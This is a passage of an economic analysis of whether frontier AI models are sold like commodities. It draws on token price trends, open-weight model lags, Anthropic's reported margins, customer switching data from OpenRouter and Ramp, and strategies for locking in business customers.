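The possibility of a permanent lead can still support a high price. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion as one of several competing developers and $10 trillion as a lasting leader. A 13% chance of lasting leadership would then justify a valuation of $2.2 trillion. If governments or copying reduced the leader's value to $5 trillion, the chance would need to be 30%. Buyers of OpenAI's shares can make the same calculation, so the big market delusion could arise again.

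## Are AI models sold like a commodity?

A miller can buy the same grade of wheat, the usual example of a commodity, from hundreds of farms and has no reason to pay one of them more. The price therefore stays close to the cost of growing it, and most farmers earn thin margins. AI models would be a commodity in this sense if customers could swap one developer's model for another's, prices were close to cost, and developers kept little of what they charged. Models that match what the best ones could do a year ago come fairly close. The newest models don't, although how much their developers keep depends on how one counts the cost of training.

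### The price of an ability and the price of the best model

Developers quote prices per million tokens, which are pieces of text three or four characters long. The price is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input).

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. On six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, it tracked the price of matching scores that well-known models had already reached. The price of matching OpenAI's GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $30 today would cost 75 cents a year from now. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

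The price of a typical model has fallen much more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) combined the prices of 318 models on the marketplace OpenRouter with older records going back to 2020. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.10 years (a 47% fall per year), and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years (36%). The two results are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the price of a given ability, while Du tracks the price of a class of models. A cheap model now costs about half what one cost a year ago and can do far more. Customers have received most of the progress as better models rather than lower prices.

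Falling prices don't by themselves show that AI models are a commodity, because the cost of supplying tokens is falling too. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which lowers the cost of computing by a third a year. Developers also learn to get the same ability from smaller models. Price competition alone can't explain a ninefold fall every year, because a single sevenfold cut would make a seller with an 85% margin lose money on every request if its costs stayed the same.

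Prices at the top of the range have held up. Tunguz (2026) found in May that Google's prices were tripling each year, that OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen again, and that Anthropic's prices were flat or, for its most powerful models, lower. The table shows list prices per million tokens. The Claude prices are November figures from Sacra, a research vendor. The others are July figures that PitchBook's analyst collected in Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*.

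| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5 | $30 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $2 | $12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $1 | $6 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $2 | $6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |

Open-weight models that come close to the frontier are cheaper, but not dramatically so. In September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. That model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. The price difference is much larger for routine work, up to 50 times according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in Axios' *AI race splits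 in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

These prices allow a rough estimate of what closed developers earn on each request. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should keep its price fairly near the cost of running it. If a closed model of similar ability costs about the same to run, open-weight prices at 30% and 60% of the closed model's price imply that the closed developer keeps between 40% and 70% of what it charges after running costs. The estimate could be well off if the closed models are much larger or smaller than the open ones.

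### Why customers spend more as work gets cheaper

According to Armstrong's newsletter essay on Anthropic's prospectus, *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (2026), the company says each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. Customers then need to run 33% to 82% more tasks to keep its revenue constant.

Business customers who were paying Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much. If two releases during the year each cut the cost of a task by 35%, those customers are running about 21 times as many tasks. Some tasks that were too expensive have become worth doing, and customers now give models longer jobs, in which a model may call itself dozens of times.

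Armstrong points out that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model in November 2025, and that quarterly growth then rose from 48% to 132%. But Anthropic released a better model at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the growth was due to the lower price.

Anthropic estimates that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its sales by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. That is 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, or about 13% a year if it continued. Sellers of a true commodity with costs falling this fast would have to cut prices much more.

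Willingness to pay for a better model is concentrated in programming. Armstrong notes that business users who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. So the evidence that customers will keep paying for the best model is mostly about programmers.

### How close are the substitutes?

An open-weight model limits what a closed developer can charge only if it can do the same job. Researchers usually measure an open model's distance from the frontier in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high as a given open model. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score of 337 93 days earlier. The lag was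 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, and its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied the method to cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Mozilla measured the length of task that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks with public questions and eight whose questions are secret. The lags differ widely:

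| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
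| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most to customers. Developers can train on questions that resemble public ones, deliberately or not, which raises scores more than it improves the models. A customer's own work is more like a private benchmark because no developer has seen it. A customer who relies on public leaderboards may therefore find that an open model is several months further behind closed models than expected.

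Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier also depend on the index used. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, using a different mix of tests, found that no open model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 that December, about seven months later.

Some businesses already find open models good enough for demanding work. According to Sacra, the programming company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American hosts offer the newer Kimi K3 and promise not to keep customer data. Mozilla found that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

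Nathan Lambert expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive automation, but thinks closed developers could keep a lead where they can train directly on their users' feedback (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). He also wrote in Interconnects that Kimi K3 had shortened open models' lag behind closed ones to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from the 6 to 9 months people had been debating.

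Some of Anthropic's customers were using Claude to build substitutes for it. The company says 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its terms. Armstrong says these were mostly developers training their own models on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic cut them off in August and September. Losing these customers accounts for part of the slower growth in the third quarter.

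Open models can take a large share of queries without taking a large share of the money. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose a query costs 1 unit on a closed model and a fiftieth of that on an open one. For every 100 queries, customers then spend 5 units on closed models and 1.9 on open ones, so the closed developers still collect 72% of the money. But they would have collected 100 units by answering every query. To make up the difference, they would need customers to send them 20 times as many of the hardest queries.

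### Anthropic's case for a higher price

In his July note, Rolfes argues that Anthropic wins on value and not on price. His argument is that customers buy finished work, not tokens, and that a cheap model which fails more often can be the more expensive choice. The cost of a finished task is

cost per finished task = (*c* + *F* × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *c* is the token bill for one attempt, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *F* is what a failure costs the customer. Rolfes sets *F* at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time, and takes a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens:

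- Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 an attempt. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a finished task costs $2.56.
- Muse Spark costs about $0.13 an attempt. If it succeeds 75% of the time, a finished task costs $5.83.

The reasoning is sound, but the success rates are assumptions. Rolfes did not measure them, and the result depends on them almost entirely. The formula also gives the most Anthropic could charge per attempt before Muse Spark became the cheaper choice:

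| Muse Spark's success rate (Opus at 90%) | Most Anthropic could charge per attempt |
|---|---|
| 75% | $3.55 |
| 80% | $2.27 |
| 85% | $1.13 |
| 90% | $0.13 |

With a 15-point lead in reliability over Muse Spark, Anthropic could charge six times its actual price of $0.60. With no lead, it would have to match Muse Spark's price. The premium lasts only as long as the lead, which rivals can close within months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is already a closer competitor. Rolfes assumes that it succeeds 88% of the time, in which case Anthropic could raise its price by only about 9% before Gemini became cheaper. At equal reliability, Gemini would cost about 15% less per finished task.

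The cost of failure also varies with the work. It is close to zero for a first draft but can be hundreds of dollars for a wrong answer that reaches a customer or regulator. Rolfes therefore expects high prices for work where mistakes are expensive and a price war for the rest. He estimates that the first category accounts for a little over half of business spending on AI agents.

Rolfes also said he would be wrong, and a real price war would have begun, if Anthropic or OpenAI cut a flagship's price by 15% or more before the end of August. He gave Anthropic a 70% chance of holding its price. Opus 5.5 now costs 20% less than Opus 4.8 did, which exceeds his threshold, though the cut came with a later model. The price of Anthropic's most expensive models has stayed at $10 and $50.

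His estimate of what the price war costs the sellers is less reliable. He puts the cost of serving a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens, which implies a gross margin of about 72% for Opus 4.8 and minus 65% for Muse Spark. But he applies the same serving cost to every model, and a small model such as GPT-5.6 Luna almost certainly costs less to run than Opus. Prices at the bottom of the market are probably near cost, as they would be for a commodity, and some may be below it.

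### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's margins can be checked directly from its accounts. The table shows its quarterly revenue, spending on computing and infrastructure, and operating result for 2026, in billions of dollars. Sacra and Rijo took the figures from the prospectus, and the first-quarter costs were calculated by subtraction.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
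| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | +8% | −3% |

Computing cost 172% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, so its share of revenue has fallen sharply over a year despite rising in the latest quarter. The second quarter's margin after computing was 52% according to the accounts, compared with the roughly 44% PitchBook had estimated before they were public.

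Anthropic's third-quarter loss came partly from the $5 billion of short-term computing, which the company says cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Anthropic has not said how much extra it pays for short-term computing. If the price is double that of multi-year contracts, such contracts would have saved $2.5 billion in the quarter and cut computing costs to 43% of revenue. Anthropic's preferred measure, which excludes employees' share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Share-based pay is a cost to shareholders, so excluding it makes the results look too good.

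Long-term computing contracts are cheaper, but Anthropic must pay for them even if demand slows. It has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, it would need sales of about $120 billion over that year, compared with an annual run-rate of $81 billion at the start. That is well within reach at recent growth rates. But at the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of Anthropic's own commitments for the year.

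### Training as a running cost

Models released in the six months to 30 September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so older models earned less than $3.4 billion. Armstrong calls this a six-month half-life and compares AI developers to film studios, whose success depends on their next release. The half-life is shorter than six months, since in a steady market a model with a six-month half-life would still earn half its initial revenue after six months. Fast growth exaggerates the effect a little, because new customers start with the newest model.

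Customers who switch from an old Claude model to a new one are still Anthropic's customers, so the short life of each model doesn't prove that the products are interchangeable. Anthropic's revenue appears to follow the quality of its latest release. Mowshowitz links its slower third quarter to users disliking several Opus versions while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI's sales then stalled in the autumn after the weak reception of GPT-6.2. If customers saw no difference between models, a disappointing release would hardly affect sales.

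For shareholders, the short life matters because it decides how to treat the cost of training. For the same third quarter, Anthropic's margin can be any of these:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to answer customers (Tunguz's estimate) | 85% |
| All computing, including research and training | 42% |
| All running costs except share-based pay and donations | 15% |
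| All running costs | −3% |

People who prefer the higher figures argue that each model pays for itself. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion training a model, which brings in $10 billion the next year and costs $2 billion to serve. The model makes a profit of $4 billion, but the developer breaks even that year because it also spends $8 billion training a successor. If sales and costs keep doubling, the developer will report no profit each year even though every model is profitable.

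The profit appears only when training costs grow more slowly. A developer can't just choose to slow that growth, because its customers would leave for a rival's newer model, as the theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts. Since most of a model's revenue arrives within six months, the 42% remains a better starting point for a forecast than the 85%.

OpenAI's reported accounts look much worse, with an operating margin of roughly minus 135% in the latest quarter. A chart in Rolfes's July note showed a full-year loss of $14.0 billion, barely more than the $13.5 billion reported for that quarter alone. Either OpenAI's costs have risen very quickly or the two figures measure different things. Outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts.

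Anthropic and OpenAI also record some sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps on some of its partner sales. If the provider takes $20 and other costs are $50, the profit is $30 under both methods, but the margin is 30% by Anthropic's and 37.5% by OpenAI's. The difference makes Anthropic's revenue look larger and its margin lower, so it can't explain why OpenAI's margin is so much worse.

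### Two or three giant models, or something like databases

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, describes a range of possible outcomes. At one end, two or three giant models run half of everything and can charge what they like. At the other, models resemble databases. There are millions of them, large and small, and most of the value lies in the software that companies build on top. In an extreme version, software routers auction each task among hundreds of low-margin suppliers. Evans thinks the outcome depends on four things:

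- **How many customers need the best model.** Programmers clearly pay for it. For most other work the evidence is thin, and many routine jobs already run on cheaper models.
- **Whether the frontier keeps moving.** If progress slowed, open models would catch up within months and the premium would disappear. So far it has not slowed, which favours the leaders.
- **Whether the leaders stay close to one another.** A gap of two points in reliability between Anthropic and Google, if Rolfes's guess is right, leaves little room for high prices.
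- **Whether the model or the software around it earns the money.** Anthropic's heaviest users work through Claude Code, its own software, which suggests that it is selling more than tokens. Cursor's use of an open model shows that a rival tool can do without Claude.

Evans leans towards the commodity end, arguing that current market conditions all point that way and that any other outcome requires something to change. He put gross margins on answering requests at 40% to 50% and said that training the next model cost far more than a developer's revenue. But in the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs for research and training were about $7.3 billion, less than half its revenue, and its margin on serving customers was probably well above 50%.

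Evans could reply that the shortage of computing power is holding prices up for now. Anthropic's third-quarter results give some support for this. The company was so short of capacity that it paid a premium for $5 billion of computing, but it still gave up $600 million in price cuts and discounts. A seller with no close rivals would normally raise prices in a shortage. Anthropic may have cut them partly because its own costs per task had fallen, or because it wanted customers to get used to handing over more work. Either way, it charged less than the shortage alone would have allowed.

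## Do customers stay with one supplier?

A developer whose rivals have caught up can still earn high profits if its customers find it expensive to leave. *Lock-in* means that switching costs keep a customer with one supplier even when another makes a better offer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on cheap Chinese models, gives examples of these costs. A business that changes models would have to redo much of the work it did to connect the old model to its other software, collect instructions that work well with it, and build tests around its behavior.

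A customer gains by moving when

*s* × *B* × *T* > *C*

where *s* is the share of its bill that it would save, *B* is the yearly bill, *T* is how many years the saving lasts, and *C* is the cost of moving. Suppose a business spends $2 million a year on Claude and moving would cost $500,000. If it expects the saving to last a year, it stays unless a rival would cut its bill by more than 25%. If it expects Anthropic to match the rival within three months, it stays at any price. So the frequent changes of leader in AI can themselves discourage smaller customers from switching.

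A customer that already pays two developers has done most of what switching between them requires. It can shift work from one to the other without cancelling anything, so a developer may keep the customer and still lose most of the revenue from it.

### How quickly buyers change models

OpenRouter lets a buyer switch models by editing one line of text. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied its traffic during 2025, along with records of businesses that used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud from mid-2023 to mid-2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

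The leading developer on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, Google then reached just over 40%, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten models that handled about 60% of traffic in December had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly spending on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median frontier model lost half its share of spending within twelve weeks of its launch period, and kept about 4% after a year. Spending in dollars fell much less, because total spending grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. The median model still on sale after a year earned 8% less than at the start.

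Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of the frontier. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, and price cuts explain almost none of the loss. Demirer and colleagues found a different pattern in the days around a launch. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. Both findings can be right if customers upgrade within a family at each launch, then switch to rivals over the following months as those rivals release better models.

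Shareholders own the developer rather than a single model, so they should care more about how long the developer's general ability keeps its value. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this ability loses 39% to 50% of its value a year. A single model loses value much faster, but a developer that stopped improving would still lose about half its advantage in 12 to 17 months.

How long customers stay with a model also depends on the task. A frontier model's share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play traffic in seven months, while its share of translation traffic does not decline. Switching models is equally easy for all three tasks. People who use OpenRouter for translation probably stay because the old model is good enough, which gives its developer little protection against a cheaper one.

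### Why buyers don't all chase the lowest price

Several companies host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, so their products are nearly identical. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains only about 12% more traffic, whereas almost every buyer of a true commodity would move to the cheapest seller. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate covers only short-run reactions.

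Closed models also kept about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, even though they averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open models averaged $0.23. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats this as evidence of switching costs. That inference is weak, because OpenRouter's users face almost no switching costs. Demirer and colleagues more plausibly suggest that closed models may have abilities that benchmarks miss, or that buyers may trust the developers of closed models more with private data.

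*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that across models, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It concludes that the market is not yet a commodity market. But cheaper models are usually weaker, so this comparison can't show whether customers are loyal to a supplier or just prefer better models.

Azure's records show more attachment to a single model. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of the businesses used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of the rest put more than 90% of their usage on one model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly trying out the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a business's second model often came from the same developer as its first. The records therefore provide little evidence about loyalty to a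 developer.

OpenRouter's users, however, are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch. Few large companies with negotiated contracts use it, and Zhang and colleagues expect those companies to switch more slowly once they have tested a model in their own systems. The twelve-week half-life is best treated as a measure of how quickly customers switch when they face almost no switching costs.

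### A new leader with few departures

Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI developer. In October 2025, OpenAI had two and a half times as many paying customers in this group as Anthropic (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that 16% of businesses paid both companies in January 2026, twice the share a year earlier. His November update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), has the latest figures.

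| Month | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Pay for any AI | Pay both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% | 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | — | — |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The last column is calculated from the others. 44.8% of businesses pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, but only 56.8% pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both. That minimum is half of the businesses that pay for AI, up from a third in January.

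Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* implies that 39.6% of businesses paid OpenAI in May, seven points more than in April. That jump probably reflects a change in the sample or method, so OpenAI's rise from 32.3% to 40.6% is not reliable evidence of growth. Since June, Anthropic's share has risen by about two points and OpenAI's by one, so Anthropic's recent gains have not come from customers leaving OpenAI. Some may have left in April, when OpenAI's share fell by nearly three points.

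Kharazian sees two ways to interpret the overlap. Businesses may want different tools for different teams and keep paying for both, or they may be testing a second supplier before choosing one. In the first case, neither developer has to win outright, but each competes with a rival its customers already use. In the second, many of today's customers will drop one of the two developers.

Spending has shifted between suppliers faster than customers have. In the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models on OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Ramp's data also showed spending on OpenAI's Astra overtaking spending on Anthropic's Fable that month, though Anthropic still had more paying customers.

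New suppliers can also gain customers quickly. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Kharazian expects three-way competition that will push prices down.

### Cheaper models, mostly from the same developers

In the third quarter of 2026, many businesses began using cheaper models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid fell to $0.68 per million tokens, 41% below the peak in March. Price cuts account for part of the drop. Some businesses also told their staff to use mid-priced models by default, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%.

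A month after its release, Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concluded that it had found an upper limit on what businesses will pay for a better model. That conclusion looks premature, since frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

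Most of the businesses that economised did not move to open-weight models. Ramp estimates open-weight use from payments to platforms that offer many models. About 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI used such platforms in August, up from 4.5% in January. The share using open-weight models is probably lower, because the platforms also offer closed models. In June, 93% of the businesses using these platforms also paid Anthropic and 86% paid OpenAI.

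The small number of users may understate the threat to revenue. The median user of these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, 23 times the median for all businesses that pay for AI, so a few heavy users could shift a lot of revenue by switching. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

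A developer can keep a customer and still lose revenue if the customer switches to one of its cheaper models. Anthropic charges half as much per token for Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5.5, so a customer that switches from Opus to Sonnet must use twice as many tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

### What 900% retention measures

Anthropic's strongest evidence that customers stay is its net revenue retention of about 900%. This is the amount last year's customers pay now divided by the amount they paid then. Armstrong notes that the highest figure any listed software company had previously reported was 189%, by the data company Snowflake in 2019, and that the median is 110%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts only "qualified customers" and leaves out individual subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, but no reasonable change of definition would eliminate the difference. More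 than 11,000 customers now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

The figure combines customers who stay, customers who leave and growth in what the remaining ones spend. When spending grows quickly, it hides departures. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 a year ago:

| What the customers did | Paid now | Net revenue retention | Customers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stayed and now pay $9 each | $900 | 900% | 100% |
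| 60 left and the other 40 now pay $22.50 each | $900 | 900% | 40% |

Investors usually distinguish the two cases by gross revenue retention, which deducts what customers stopped paying and ignores what others added. It would be 100% in the first case and 40% in the second.

Anthropic could be losing share of its customers' AI spending even if none of them leave. If a customer's total AI spending grew twelvefold, as spending on OpenRouter did over a typical model's first year, and its payments to Anthropic grew ninefold, Anthropic's share would have fallen by a quarter.

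High retention is also weak evidence of how customers behave when they have a reason to leave. Last year's customers added eight-ninths of their current spending during the year, so few of them have had to decide whether to renew at this level. A better test would be a period when a rival clearly had the better model and customers' budgets had stopped growing.

If the cost of switching suppliers stays fixed, lock-in weakens as a customer's spending grows. A business that spends $2 million a year and would pay $500,000 to switch must save 25% on its bill to recover that cost within a year. If its annual bill grows to $18 million, it needs to save only 2.8%. Anthropic's largest customers are therefore the most likely to benefit from switching, unless their switching costs grow with their use.

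Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. Most are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital backing, so they are likely to cut spending at the same time. If the whole group cut its spending by a third, the two developers would lose 27% of this revenue. The group's median spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, perhaps because many engineers were on holiday, but reached a new high of $10,200 a month by October.

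### How business software escaped the commodity trap

In *Up the Stack*, Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur say they think AI developers will lock customers in later, by selling something other than models. They agree with the pessimists that the best models are much alike, developers face similar costs, and customers can leave easily, so Bertrand competition should eventually push model prices towards the cost of computing. They think the current capacity shortage is temporary.

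Business software has avoided this outcome and kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: another copy costs nothing to make, customers find it very hard to leave, and the code stays useful for so long that its maker can spread the cost of writing it over decades of sales.

Tunguz estimates that Anthropic's gross margin is already higher than that of software companies. But its models earn most of their revenue within six months, and a software company that had to rewrite its product twice a year would not be very profitable either, whatever its gross margin.

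Narayanan and Kapur see two ways out for AI developers. One is something close to a monopoly, which they think is unlikely. The other is to move "up the stack", meaning to sell products and services built on the models:

- **Products.** Customers of ChatGPT and Claude Code buy a complete tool, which is harder to replace than a model.
- **Business software.** The developers build AI into the systems where companies keep their records, in competition with Microsoft and others.
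- **Tailored projects.** A developer's engineers redesign a customer's work around its models.
- **Digital workers.** An agent joins a team as an employee would. Narayanan and Kapur give Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major developer.

A digital worker would learn how every team in a company operates. Unless the company could transfer that knowledge, it could never replace the worker. Narayanan and Kapur think this would be stronger lock-in than any business software has achieved, so they expect companies to resist it.

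They also describe how each way of holding customers might fail:

| Means of attachment | How it could keep a customer | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Stored context, such as memory, documents and custom skills | A new supplier would have to rebuild it | Most company data is in other firms' systems, and open standards could make agents easy to replace |
| Add-ons and shared data | More users would attract more add-ons and improve the models | OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed, and companies are reluctant to share their data |
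| Contracts and bundles | Customers promise to spend, or get AI with software they already buy | Skilled buyers insist on being able to leave, and Microsoft and Google have more to bundle |
| Habit and trust | Staff learn one tool, forget how to work without it, or like its manner | The effects are new and researchers understand them poorly |
| Payment by result | Once customers depend on it, the supplier takes a share of what they save | Results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate |

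Some users are already attached to a particular model out of habit. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back. For businesses, trust may matter more than habit. Customers can't easily judge the quality of legal advice, even after they receive it, and the same is true of AI help with work that depends on judgement, so they tend to stay with a supplier they trust.

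### Are the new forms of attachment working?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 169 people at organisations with 100 or more employees in August. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 69% had made them their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Marshall points out that spending data don't show whether a company is trying out a platform or building on it, so Anthropic's lead among paying customers may reflect less commitment than it appears to. The samples are small, and the platform in first place has changed with nearly every wave of the survey, partly because the respondents changed.

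The survey also asked who would control companies' agents by the end of 2026, meaning who would decide what each agent may do and what happens when one fails. A quarter of respondents expected a model developer to do this. A third expected to combine a developer's tools with outside ones, which would make the developer easier to replace. Asked for their main concern about leaving control to a model developer, 28% chose inflexibility and 16% chose lock-in.

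Buyers have committed to little in advance. Anthropic's customers have promised to spend $13.8 billion, about ten weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital asset company Fireblocks, says "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". The advisory firm Forrester tells clients to resist long contracts and consider using several models. Its *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also predicts that Anthropic may buy software companies, put Claude into their products and block other models.

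Contracts for AI products are growing, but model developers may not benefit. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* put the average contract at $530,000 in 2025 and projected $1 million for 2026. Many of the largest contracts were for products, such as customer service agents, that aren't tied to a particular model developer. Even if customers stay with those products, the companies that make them can still choose whichever model is cheapest.

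So far the developers' own products have been most successful among programmers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but Kharazian thinks this work suits cheaper, faster models.

### Could AI agents do the work of switching?

Companies have found business software hard to replace partly because people had to rewrite every connection to it by hand. AI agents can now do much of that programming, which should make it cheaper to replace business software and to switch AI developers.

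The effect depends on how much of the cost is programming. Suppose moving costs $500,000, of which $400,000 is for rewriting connections and instructions, and agents cut that part to $50,000. The other $100,000, for testing, approval and retraining staff, doesn't change. The business with a $2 million bill would then move for a saving of 7.5% instead of 25%. If programming were only $100,000 of the total and agents cut it in the same proportion, the business would still need to save about 21%. A bank that must get every new system approved by its risk managers therefore gains less from agents than a startup does.

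Agents can also run tests, but only where a company has written down what a good answer looks like. Programming suits this well because code usually comes with tests, and it is also where models lose share fastest on OpenRouter. Easy checking may make switching easier, though programmers may also switch faster because they have the most to gain from a better model.

The effect of stored context is harder to predict. If the context consists of documents and written instructions, a rival's agent could probably read them and take over. If it includes a model the developer has trained for the customer, or memory the developer won't export, an agent can't move it. Customers who insist on holding these records themselves would therefore remain mostly free to leave.

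Easier switching would also help AI developers, because the same agents could move a company's records out of its existing business software. Narayanan and Kapur think business software is where AI developers are weakest against Microsoft and others. With such agents, Anthropic could win customers from established software companies more easily, but would find it harder to keep them.

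## Who made the money in smartphones, and is AI like that?

Smartphones show how much it matters whether customers can leave easily. Someone who replaces a Xiaomi phone with a Samsung one keeps the same apps, because both run Android, an operating system that Google lets manufacturers use for free. Someone who gives up an iPhone has to replace the apps they bought and learn a different system. Apple has taken most of the industry's profit for over a decade, and hundreds of Android makers have shared the rest. People who doubt the valuations of AI companies usually compare them to the Android makers, but an investor could equally hope to have found the next Apple.

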